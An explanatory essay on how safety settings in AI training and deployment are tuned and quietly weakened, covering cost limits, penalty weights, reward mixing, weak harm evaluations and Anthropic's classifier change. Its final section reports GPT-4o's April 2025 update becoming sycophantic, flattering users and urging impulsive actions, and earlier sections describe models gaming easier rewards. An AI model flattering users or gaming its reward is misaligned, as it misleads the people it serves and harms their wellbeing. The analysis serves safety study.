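# How safety hyperparameters get loosened under pressure to perform

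## What a safety setting is and how it gets tuned

A safety setting is any adjustable number or switch that controls how strictly a developer holds an AI system to a safety limit. Developers choose most of these values by trying several and comparing the results. Suppose an engineer trains a chatbot ten times, changing only the penalty that training subtracts from its score for an unsafe answer. The chatbot trained with the smallest penalty answers almost everything, including requests for help with a poisoning. The one trained with the largest refuses to answer questions about cleaning with bleach. The engineer has to pick one of the ten to release and has no formula for choosing, so the decision depends on which scores are available and how much the engineer can trust each one.

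Published research contains many choices of this kind. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, trained a small language model at eight penalties between 5 and 50 and chose 30. Low penalties were too weak to move the model away from unsafe answers, and at 40 and above the model became less helpful without becoming any safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, tried seven penalties between 0.01 and 100 and found that values at both ends of the range improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Engineers call this a sweep, which means training or testing a system at many values of a setting to choose one.

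The penalty in these examples is a hyperparameter, a number that people set, unlike the millions or billions of internal values that training adjusts. A safety setting that acts during training is a safety hyperparameter. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and becomes more likely to take actions that scored well. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt, the action is the response, and the policy is the model itself.

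Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train language models from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that this reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues asked their annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Alongside the reward model, they trained a cost model that gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

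Other safety settings act on the finished product. A refusal is a response that declines a request. A safety classifier is a separate, usually small model that scores prompts or responses for danger, and the product blocks or reroutes whatever scores above a threshold. Any such safeguard can treat a harmless request as dangerous (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a miss). When the model itself declines harmless requests, the error is usually called over-refusal.

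### Two ways of writing a limit down

Most training methods that include a safety limit use one of two general forms. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the constrained form:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is the total reward it earns on average, C(π) is the total cost it runs up on average, and d is the cost limit, the amount of measured unsafe behaviour that the developer will allow. The penalised form folds both quantities into one score:

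maximise R(π) − w · C(π)

The penalty weight, w, sets how much extra reward makes up for one unit of cost.

The forms are closely related. A common way to solve the constrained problem is to turn it into the penalised one and adjust the weight during training, in which case the weight is a Lagrange multiplier. Nguyen and colleagues also note that, under mild assumptions, a penalty growing without bound leads to the same policy as a strict ban on unsafe answers. The forms differ in what a person can learn from the setting. A cost limit is a maximum level of harm, as measured by the cost model, so an outsider can ask whether the finished system stays under it. With a penalty weight, the level of harm depends on how the penalty balances against reward, and a developer can find that level only by running the training.

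Even with a cost limit, d, readers need the formula to know whether a larger value is looser or stricter. In Bista's version, a larger d permits more harm. Dai and colleagues add their d to the average cost and require the sum to stay at or below zero, so in their code a larger d is stricter.

Four kinds of safety setting are common in practice. Cost limits cap how much measured unsafe behaviour a training method allows. Penalty weights set how much reward a model loses for that behaviour. KL coefficients, written β, set how strongly training penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier version whose behaviour the developers already know. Refusal and filter settings determine how readily a model declines requests and how high a classifier's score must be to trigger a filter.

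### Moving along a curve and reaching a better one

If the engineer plots the ten runs on a chart, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other, the points trace a trade-off curve, which is the set of safety and performance results that one system can reach as a setting varies. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) gives an example, using a method that mixes the word predictions of a more cautious "anchor" model into those of Llama-3.1-8B. One setting controls the share of the mixture. Increasing it from 0.10 to 0.50 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 38% to 91%, but it also raised over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, from 6.7% to 24.4%.

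Loosening means changing a setting so that more unsafe behaviour gets through. On the chart, loosening moves the system along the curve toward usefulness, and tightening moves it back. Improving a safeguard puts the system on a better curve, where the developer can have fewer misses and fewer false positives at once. Turning the *ALIGNBEAM* dial from 0.50 down to 0.10 would be loosening, even if it helped users with innocent questions. Training the anchor model to distinguish prompts that only look suspicious from dangerous ones would be an improvement.

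There is decent evidence that better trade-off curves exist. Dai and colleagues compared seven fixed penalty weights with one that adjusts itself during training, and the adjusting weight beat even the two moderate fixed weights, 1 and 2. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier methods fell along a frontier and their own landed beyond it, on both models they trained. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tested weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and also reached a better balance of harmlessness and helpfulness than competing methods. In each case, though, the researchers who proposed the method also ran the competing methods, and the models were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

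In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open-weight models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model operates simulated tools and receives separate scores for safety and helpfulness. Some runs trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one after the other, and some for both together. The results all fell near a single line on which higher helpfulness went with lower safety (R² = 0.77, so the line accounts for 77% of the variation). This included the runs trained for both together, even though their training data contained examples that scored well on both. Plaut was not proposing a new method, used a plain one, and allows that specialised methods might do better. Still, a developer who announces a better balance between safety and helpfulness may only have chosen a different point on the same line.

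The same experiments also offer some reassurance, because 84% of the safety gain survived when Plaut trained models for safety first and then for helpfulness. The helpfulness training moved the models only a short way toward the helpful end of the line.

Teams often build a better classifier and pick a more permissive threshold for it in the same release. Misses could then rise, fall or stay level, depending on how much of the improvement the team used to make the system more useful. Only before-and-after figures for both misses and false alarms can show how the team used the improvement.

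A safety setting can also weaken without anyone changing it. Its effective strength is how much it constrains behaviour in practice, which depends on the rest of the setup as well as the written value. Bista gives the example of a robot with a penalty of −100 for a collision. The robot may still collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, or if the designer scaled the penalty wrongly. Suppose the engineer with the ten runs sets a penalty of 30 while rewards range from 0 to 10. An unsafe answer then always scores lower than a safe one. If a colleague later installs a reward model whose scores range from 0 to 100 and leaves the penalty at 30, an unsafe answer can easily earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

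Other settings can also weaken the penalty. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues start from implies that, for two answers with equal reward, the penalty multiplies the odds of the unsafe one by e^(−w/β), where β is the KL coefficient. With w = 1, the penalty cuts those odds by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but only about 148 when β is 0.2. Raising β therefore removes much of the penalty's effect if the reference model often gives unsafe answers, though little is lost if it almost never does. The change can look cautious because it keeps the model closer to its reference. A heavier weight on helpfulness has a similar effect. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, a 2026 paper on training for conversations that include images, varied that weight and found that models with too much of it could no longer keep to their safety constraints.

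### Why the two sides get unequal measurement

Usefulness is easy to measure. Every prompt in a helpfulness test yields a score, so a few thousand prompts can distinguish two runs that differ by a point or two. After release, developers get complaints and usage figures daily. Serious harm is rare, and most tests for it find none.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful answers. If a model answers 1% of some class of prompts harmfully, testing it on 299 of them is enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. Many public test sets are larger than that, but rarer harms are harder to detect. Suppose one setting gives a harmful answer to 1 in 2,000 prompts and another to 1 in 1,000, and both are tested on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. The safer setting gives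 no harmful answers about 77% of the time and the riskier one about 59% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a setting is the safer one. Over a million such prompts, the riskier setting would give 500 more harmful answers. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur calculates, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

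Asking each question only once also misses some of the risk, because a language model draws its answers at random and can refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Sweeps commonly use a single answer per prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues did, which can make two runs look equally safe when they are not.

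This matters for the engineer's choice because the score table gives more information about helpfulness than about serious harms. When the engineer lowers the penalty, the helpfulness score rises while the count of serious harms stays at zero, so the change appears to have no downside. A later team can lower the penalty again on the same evidence, and the total reduction can become large without anyone being careless.

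Better methods narrow the gap. Angell and colleagues steered a model toward unsafe answers, counted them, and corrected the count for the steering. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could detect probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Kaur argues that when testers adapt their attacks, a few attempts that usually break an unsafe model and seldom break a safe one provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Neither approach helps detect harms that testers have not thought to look for or that their scoring method cannot recognise.

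### Settings that start too strict

Many engineers would object to treating every reduction in a safety setting as a loss. The first value is a guess, often made before the system had any real users, and it can be too cautious as easily as too lax. As Dai and colleagues point out, a model that refuses to answer counts as safe but is of no use to anyone. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, lowering the penalty from 50 to 30 increased helpfulness without reducing harmlessness. In *ALIGNBEAM*, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 90.4% at a setting of 0.75, slightly lower than at 0.50, so the stricter setting gave no extra protection. Correcting values like these is ordinary engineering and shouldn't be called loosening.

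A prominent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with classifiers that sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons, and it accepted a great many false positives to block that help. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said in June that it was starting out conservative and would refine the safeguards over time. Developers complained, and the founder of one company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology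 fallbacks to the older model by about 85% in the company's testing.

Constantin's article describes this change as loosening in the headline and as "a rewrite, not a removal" in the text. Both descriptions could be right. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content its classifiers allow, and new rules can make a classifier more accurate, more permissive, or both. Users would notice an 85% drop in fallbacks in any of these cases. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests, labelled by a standard that did not change with the rules, and count how many each one missed.

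## Cost limits in constrained reinforcement learning

Of all safety settings, a cost limit is the closest to a direct measure of how much harm a developer will accept. Researchers have mostly studied these limits with simulated robots, because a simulator can count every collision, which lets them measure how changing the limit affects harm and performance.

Constrained reinforcement learning models a task as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d, on the average total cost, C(π), of a policy π. Training maximises the policy's average total reward, R(π), within that limit.

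### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Searching only among policies that obey the limit is difficult, so many methods use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, the self-adjusting penalty weight described earlier. The quantity to maximise is the Lagrangian:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps: it improves the policy while λ stays fixed, then measures the new policy's cost and updates λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning code, gives the usual update rule:

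λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each adjustment. The maximum keeps λ from turning negative, which would reward the robot for doing harm.

Suppose η is 0.05 and a robot has a cost of 35 per episode (one attempt at its task). With a limit of 25, the robot is 10 over, so each update raises λ by 0.5. With a limit of 40, it is 5 under, so each update lowers λ by 0.25. If λ starts at 1 and the robot's behaviour does not change, four updates raise λ to 3 under the first limit, which increases the penalty, and lower it to 0 under the second, which removes the penalty.

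The term λd is the same for every policy, so at any given λ the robot learns the same thing whatever the limit d is. The limit affects training only by changing λ, so anything that slows or stops those changes weakens the limit, even if nobody edits d.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) explains that earlier mathematical work showed that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one when λ takes its best value, and that updates converge on that value if they are slow enough. The paper adds that in practice the automatic updates do not guarantee that the cost will end up under the limit.

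A robot trained this way also tends to incur about as much cost as the limit allows. When its cost drops below d, λ falls and reward counts for more, so the robot takes more risks until the cost rises again. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a series of goals among hazards. Its average cost settled at 9.06 with a limit of 10, and at 25.52 with a limit of 25. Where risk brings reward, a developer who sets a higher limit will therefore get more harm, roughly up to the new limit.

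### Where the limits come from

The best-known cost limit, 25, comes from experiments with Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI researchers published in 2019. The cost is usually the number of time steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule, for instance by touching a hazard. Since an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 lets the robot break a rule in 2.5% of them. The example in *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the SafePO code library, also sets the cost limit to 25.0, so anyone who copies the example adopts that limit without having chosen it.

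Other experiments use different cost limits. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used 25 for a simple robot that moves like a point, and 50 or 200 for a four-legged one, depending on the task. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, set the limit on the Safety Gym tasks to the average cost of a robot trained without a safety constraint. Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set the limit to an arbitrary value without checking how restrictive it is.

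A stricter limit can greatly reduce performance. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set the limit to 0 for tasks in which a robot pushes a box to a goal past obstacles. They reported that Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward, which they attributed to unstable training. Across six tasks, the two Lagrangian methods they tested succeeded in at most 11% of attempts. This may be partly because, under the update rule with a limit of 0, each violation raises λ and nothing can lower it again, since cost is never negative.

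The comparison includes no matching runs with the limit at 25, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from the limit. Pushing a box is also one of the hardest tasks in the suite, and Yang and colleagues say that earlier safe methods had made little progress on it. Most of the Lagrangian robots were not useful and still had some violations, even with the limit at 0.

Yang and colleagues' own method did much better. A planner found a path around the obstacles, and the learned part of the system only chose where to go next. The method succeeded in 55% to 88% of attempts, with an average cost below 0.5 on every task. The comparison favours it, because the planner needed to know where the obstacles were and which objects the robot could touch. The results still show that these tasks can be done with almost no violations. A limit of 25 reflects what a particular family of algorithms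 could achieve, rather than a judgement about how much contact with a hazard would be acceptable.

Choosing the limit this way is reasonable for a benchmark. If every method fails at a limit of 0, the benchmark cannot rank them, and a simulated collision hurts nobody. The choice becomes a problem when a team reuses the limit in a real product, where it looks like a safety requirement.

Teams are most likely to raise a cost limit where doing so increases reward. Spoor and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, repeated each run ten times, and plotted reward against cost. The slope of the curve shows how much reward increases with each extra unit of permitted cost. It varied between tasks and between limits on the same task. With the standard update rule, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the reward from 6.62 to 22.83 on the goal-reaching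 task. On a task where the robot runs in circles, the same change raised the measured cost from 9.61 to 19.94, while the reward went from 42.43 to 41.80, well within the variation between runs. A team working on the second task could keep the stricter limit without losing reward, but it would have to test both limits to know that.

### What an average conceals

C(π) is an average over episodes, so it can stay below the limit while some episodes exceed it. If seven episodes in ten have zero cost and the other three have a cost of 55 each, the average is 16.5, below a limit of 20. Sootla and colleagues' results for Car Goal, in which a car-like robot drives to a goal near an unsafe area, show this happening. The results include the 90% and 99% quantiles, the costs that 90% and 99% of episodes did not exceed. All the methods in the table build on TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

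| Method on Car Goal | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Task score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with no constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 | 2.96 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 | 2.91 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

Sootla and colleagues give the cost limit as 20 for a similar task with a different robot. They set the limit at the unconstrained robot's average cost in both cases, so the limit for the car was also about 20. TRPO-Lagrangian met it with a mean cost of 16.65, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, over two and a half times the limit. PID-Lagrangian, a variant with a more elaborate update rule, had a lower mean cost but a higher 99% quantile than the unconstrained robot.

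A limit this loose does little to push λ up, which probably explains why the constrained robots look so much like the unconstrained one. On Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, the limit of 10 was well below the unconstrained average cost of 18.15. TRPO-Lagrangian lowered the mean to 6.44 and the 90% quantile from 19.14 to 12.44. A limit that constrained the arm therefore did reduce costs in the worst episodes, although more than one in ten of all episodes still exceeded it. Both sets of figures come from episodes during training, and the Lagrangian methods had not settled on Reacher, so a finished policy might do somewhat better or worse.

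A limit on average cost also allows training to offset high cost in some situations with low cost in others. In an experiment with a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that the constrained methods learned to pursue the task when starting from some positions and to behave safely when starting from others. The average cost stayed under the limit, but some individual runs resembled those of a system trained without a limit.

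Two of the methods in the table constrain more than the mean cost. CVaR-Lagrangian limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes. Sauté gives the robot a running count of how much of its cost budget remains in the current episode. If the budget runs out, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward, so the robot cannot make up for one bad episode with several good ones. On Car Goal, this lowered the task score by about 5%.

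Sootla and colleagues searched for good training settings for Sauté on this task but left TRPO-Lagrangian at its defaults, so the gap in the table may overstate Sauté's advantage. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Sauté averaged a cost of 424 against a limit of 50 on one task in HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see the world through a first-person camera. Training can therefore fail to meet a constraint on every episode, even though such a constraint is stricter on paper.

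### Settings that change how strict the limit is

Less conspicuous settings, such as the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, also determine how hard training pushes toward the limit. According to OmniSafe's documentation, large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations. The SafePO example starts the multiplier, λ, at 0.001 and divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so cost begins with about 0.1% of the weight. At the example's assumed episode cost of 50 and its learning rate of 0.035, the plain update rule would raise λ by 0.875 and give cost nearly half the weight. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same rise would take ten such updates, and the robot would spend longer learning habits that carry almost no penalty.

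The plain rule also reacts late. It adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, by which time the penalty is too heavy. The robot becomes overcautious, λ falls, and violations return. Stooke and colleagues saw cycles or overshoot of this kind in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They borrowed a remedy from industrial control, the PID controller, which calculates the multiplier from three terms:

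λ = max(0, K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain rule. Adding the K_P term damped the cycles and kept reward high. Raising K_I alone also reduced violations, but high values made λ swing between extremes and lowered the final reward. An engineer who tuned the plain rule by watching reward would therefore avoid high values of K_I and accept more violations, even though the cost limit stayed the same.

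A poor choice of gains can leave the limit with almost no effect. When Spoor and colleagues ran a PID controller on the goal-reaching task with a limit of 10, the robot's average cost was 27.47. They had set K_P and K_I to 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values from 0.1 to 1, but in different code, so the numbers may not be directly comparable. The robot earned a reward of 22.34, more than three times what it earned under the plain rule, which kept the cost within the limit. A table that listed only rewards and nominal limits would make the run that broke the limit look like the best one.

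Many implementations also cap λ. Yu and colleagues used a cap of 10. They point out that, for a fixed policy, the mathematically exact choice of λ is zero when the cost is under the limit and the cap when it is over. The cap is the largest penalty the system can apply to each unit of cost. If each unit of cost brings the robot more than 10 units of reward, the robot still gains overall from exceeding the limit, and it will keep doing so however long training lasts.

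Stooke and colleagues showed that multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the required λ by 10, and training then proceeds as if the controller's gains were 10 times smaller. A fixed penalty weight would stay too low, like the penalty of 30 in the earlier example of a new reward model. An adjustable multiplier can catch up if training lasts long enough and no cap stops it. For example, a multiplier that needed to reach 2 before the change would need to reach 20 afterward, and a cap of 10 would prevent that. Stooke and colleagues proposed rescaling the cost signal to match the reward signal at each update. With this correction, training looked almost the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

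How strict a limit is depends on the scale of the costs. If a team halves the cost of each violation, a limit of 25 permits twice as many violations. Discounting, which gives later steps less weight, can also loosen a limit, and this is harder to notice. Stooke and colleagues applied their limits to undiscounted costs. If they had used a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that violated a rule at every one of 1,000 steps would have had a total cost of about 100 instead of 1,000. For violations spread evenly over the episode, a limit of 25 would then have allowed the robot to violate the rule in 25% of steps instead of 2.5%.

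Researchers are still working on better update rules. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame violations on sensitivity to settings and on the multiplier's delayed response. Their controller reduced violations by up to 74%. Yu and colleagues found that the plain rule left a robot over the limit in 38.7% of training updates on one walking task and 41.7% on another. In their main results, the same method finished both tasks with an average cost below the limit of 25. The earlier violations may not matter if the robot learns in a simulator, but they do if it learns in a real warehouse. When the cost keeps crossing the limit, whoever picks the final version can also choose between stricter and laxer ones.

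Yu and colleagues' method cut those figures to 6.7% and 13.0%. Part of the gain comes from penalising the robot sooner. Their formula adds the average cost to a second estimate that gives more weight to high-scoring episodes, and λ rises above zero when the sum exceeds the limit. If every episode has the same cost, λ starts to rise when that cost passes half the limit. To separate the effects, they tested simpler versions on the first walking task. A version with the threshold at the full limit violated the limit in 52.9% of updates, and one with the threshold at half the limit did so in 24.8%, so the earlier start accounts for much of the improvement and the adaptive formula for the rest. Average rewards ranged only from 3,169 to 3,227, so the extra strictness had little effect on reward.

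No update rule has performed best in every case. Spoor and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own, compared the plain rule with a PID controller and found that the better choice depended on the task and the cost limit.

### A cost limit for a language model

Harmful answers can't be counted the way a simulator counts collisions, so Dai and colleagues had to build a measure of cost before they could set a limit on it. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked pairs of answers by how harmful they were. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on both kinds of judgement together. It learned from the rankings which of two answers was more harmful, and the labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

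The cost model needed the safety labels. A model trained on the rankings alone agreed with the labels only 55.4% of the time, and its scores for safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. With the labels included, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first of three rounds of training. In the later rounds, which included answers to prompts that researchers had written to trick the language model, the limit relied on a cost model that was about 85% accurate.

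Dai and colleagues first required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they relaxed the constraint to a limit on the average cost. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. Safe answers have negative costs, so lowering the limit tightened it. However, a set of answers can meet the limit of −3 and still include harmful ones. For example, if ninety answers have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +15, the average is −3, but one answer in ten is seriously harmful.

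The measured results were much better than that. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The limit alone does not explain the improvement, because each round also used new training data, and from the second round on researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous version. By the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness and focused on helpfulness, as expected once the cost is under the limit.

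Unlike the plain update rule, theirs adds α · λ · (average cost − limit) to the logarithm of the multiplier λ, where α is the learning rate, set to 0.04 in the later rounds. If the average cost is 3 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 13%, but raises a multiplier of 0.1 by only about 1.2%. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period therefore recovers slowly when harmful answers return.

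The adjustable multiplier beat seven fixed weights, which is good evidence that it saves a developer from having to guess the weight. It's weaker evidence that no fixed weight could do as well, because nobody tested a weight between 2 and 5. Spoor and colleagues searched much more finely on the robot tasks, and there the best fixed multiplier often performed about as well as the adjustable ones. On the goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 25, the best fixed multiplier earned a reward of 23.80 at a cost of 25.48, compared with 22.83 at 25.52 for the plain rule for adjusting the multiplier.

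### Whether an explicit limit is easier to inspect

Defenders of cost limits can accept these weaknesses and still prefer a limit to a penalty weight, because only the limit sets a level of harm that an outsider can check. Spoor and colleagues found that the best penalty weight, or multiplier, varied greatly from task to task, and they quote an earlier paper's remark that finding it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

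The PID run that averaged a cost of 27.47 against a limit of 10 supports this view. Readers who saw only the configuration file would have believed the robot was safe, but with the measured cost as well, they would have known that something had failed. If the team had published only a penalty weight, readers could not have used the measured cost to judge whether the robot was behaving as intended.

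The argument is weaker for language models. Anyone can understand a limit on collisions, but Dai and colleagues' limit of −3 is a score on a scale that their own cost model defines. A developer could retrain the cost model to be more lenient and release a more harmful system that still meets the limit of −3. Dai and colleagues released their data and training code, so other researchers can rebuild the cost model and check what −3 permits. Outsiders could not do this if a company published only the limit.

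## Penalty weights and mixtures of reward signals

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The usual way to combine such signals, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, is to multiply each by a weight and add them up:

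r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A safety limit written as a penalty is a weighted sum of two signals, one of which lowers the answer's score. With more signals in the sum, safety can lose influence to any of the others.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal, which rewards sound advice, and 0.4 on a second signal that predicts user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary signal's weight is fixed at 1, and the developer is deciding how much weight to give the approval signal.

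| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

Training favours flattery once the added signal's weight exceeds 0.4, even though the primary weight is still 1. The added signal dilutes the primary weight, reducing its effective strength without anyone editing it. A log that recorded only edits to existing weights would show no change.

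Dilution can also build up from additions that each look harmless. Suppose three teams each propose a new signal, with a weight of 0.15, that scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher than the honest one. Any one of these signals cuts the honest answer's lead from 0.2 to 0.125, and any two cut it to 0.05. All three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.025. If each team tested only its own signal, the honest answer would still score higher in every test.

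### Why a weight means little by itself

The tipping point is 0.4 only because both signals run from 0 to 1. If the approval model scored answers out of 100, the same two answers would get 40 and 90, and the tipping point would be 0.004. Mixed scales are common. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the signal for correct formatting ran from 0 to 1 and the one for correctness ran from −3 to 3.

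A reward signal's influence on training depends on how much it varies among the answers being compared. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, generates several answers to the same prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A safety signal that gives every answer in the group the same score therefore has no effect on training for that prompt, however large its weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, warns that a signal with a wide spread can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

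Normalising the total reward also discards information. Liu and colleagues considered two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two signals. If the first answer fails on both signals and the second succeeds on one, GRPO gives them −0.71 and +0.71. It gives them the same values if the second answer succeeds on both. If the signals were helpfulness and safety, an answer that was both helpful and safe would be reinforced no more than one that was only helpful, provided the other answer was neither.

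When two reward signals conflict, as safety and helpfulness often do, an answer's gain on one offsets its loss on the other, so the answers' total rewards barely differ. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that dividing by this small spread turns random noise into a strong training signal.

Liu and colleagues propose fixing this by normalising each signal separately before applying the weights, which worked better than GRPO in their tests on tool use, mathematics and coding. It also changes the effect of a given weight. For the two answers about the business plan, separate normalisation makes the 0.2 gap on the primary signal and the 0.5 gap on approval equal, so the tipping point moves from 0.4 to 1. A weight of 0.6 on approval would then reward honesty, whereas without separate normalisation it would reward flattery. Anyone checking the weight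 would need to know which procedure the developer used.

Normalising each reward signal separately can also weaken a penalty. Suppose a safety signal gives 0 to seven answers in a group of eight and −10 to the one dangerous answer. The dangerous answer's normalised score is about −2.5. If the developer raises the penalty to −1,000, the normalised score is still about −2.5, because the spread grows by the same factor. The developer can make the penalty stricter only by raising the safety signal's weight.

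Even a well-scaled weight may fail if one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues found that models often maximised the easier reward whatever the weights, sometimes even after the researchers greatly increased the weight on the harder one. They had more success when the model earned the easier reward only if its score on the important signal reached a threshold. In the business plan example, a threshold of 0.7 on the primary signal would deny the flattering answer any credit for approval, so the honest answer would score higher at every weight. The threshold would then need watching, because lowering it to 0.6 would let the flattering answer earn that credit again. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on the accuracy and length of mathematical answers, so its value for safety signals remains to be shown.

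### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of dilution in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

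The update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, however, "these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

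OpenAI put the update through four kinds of review:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
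- Expert testers held conversations with the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include that work. The expert testers had not been told to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style.

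The company therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably do well on such a test.

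By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

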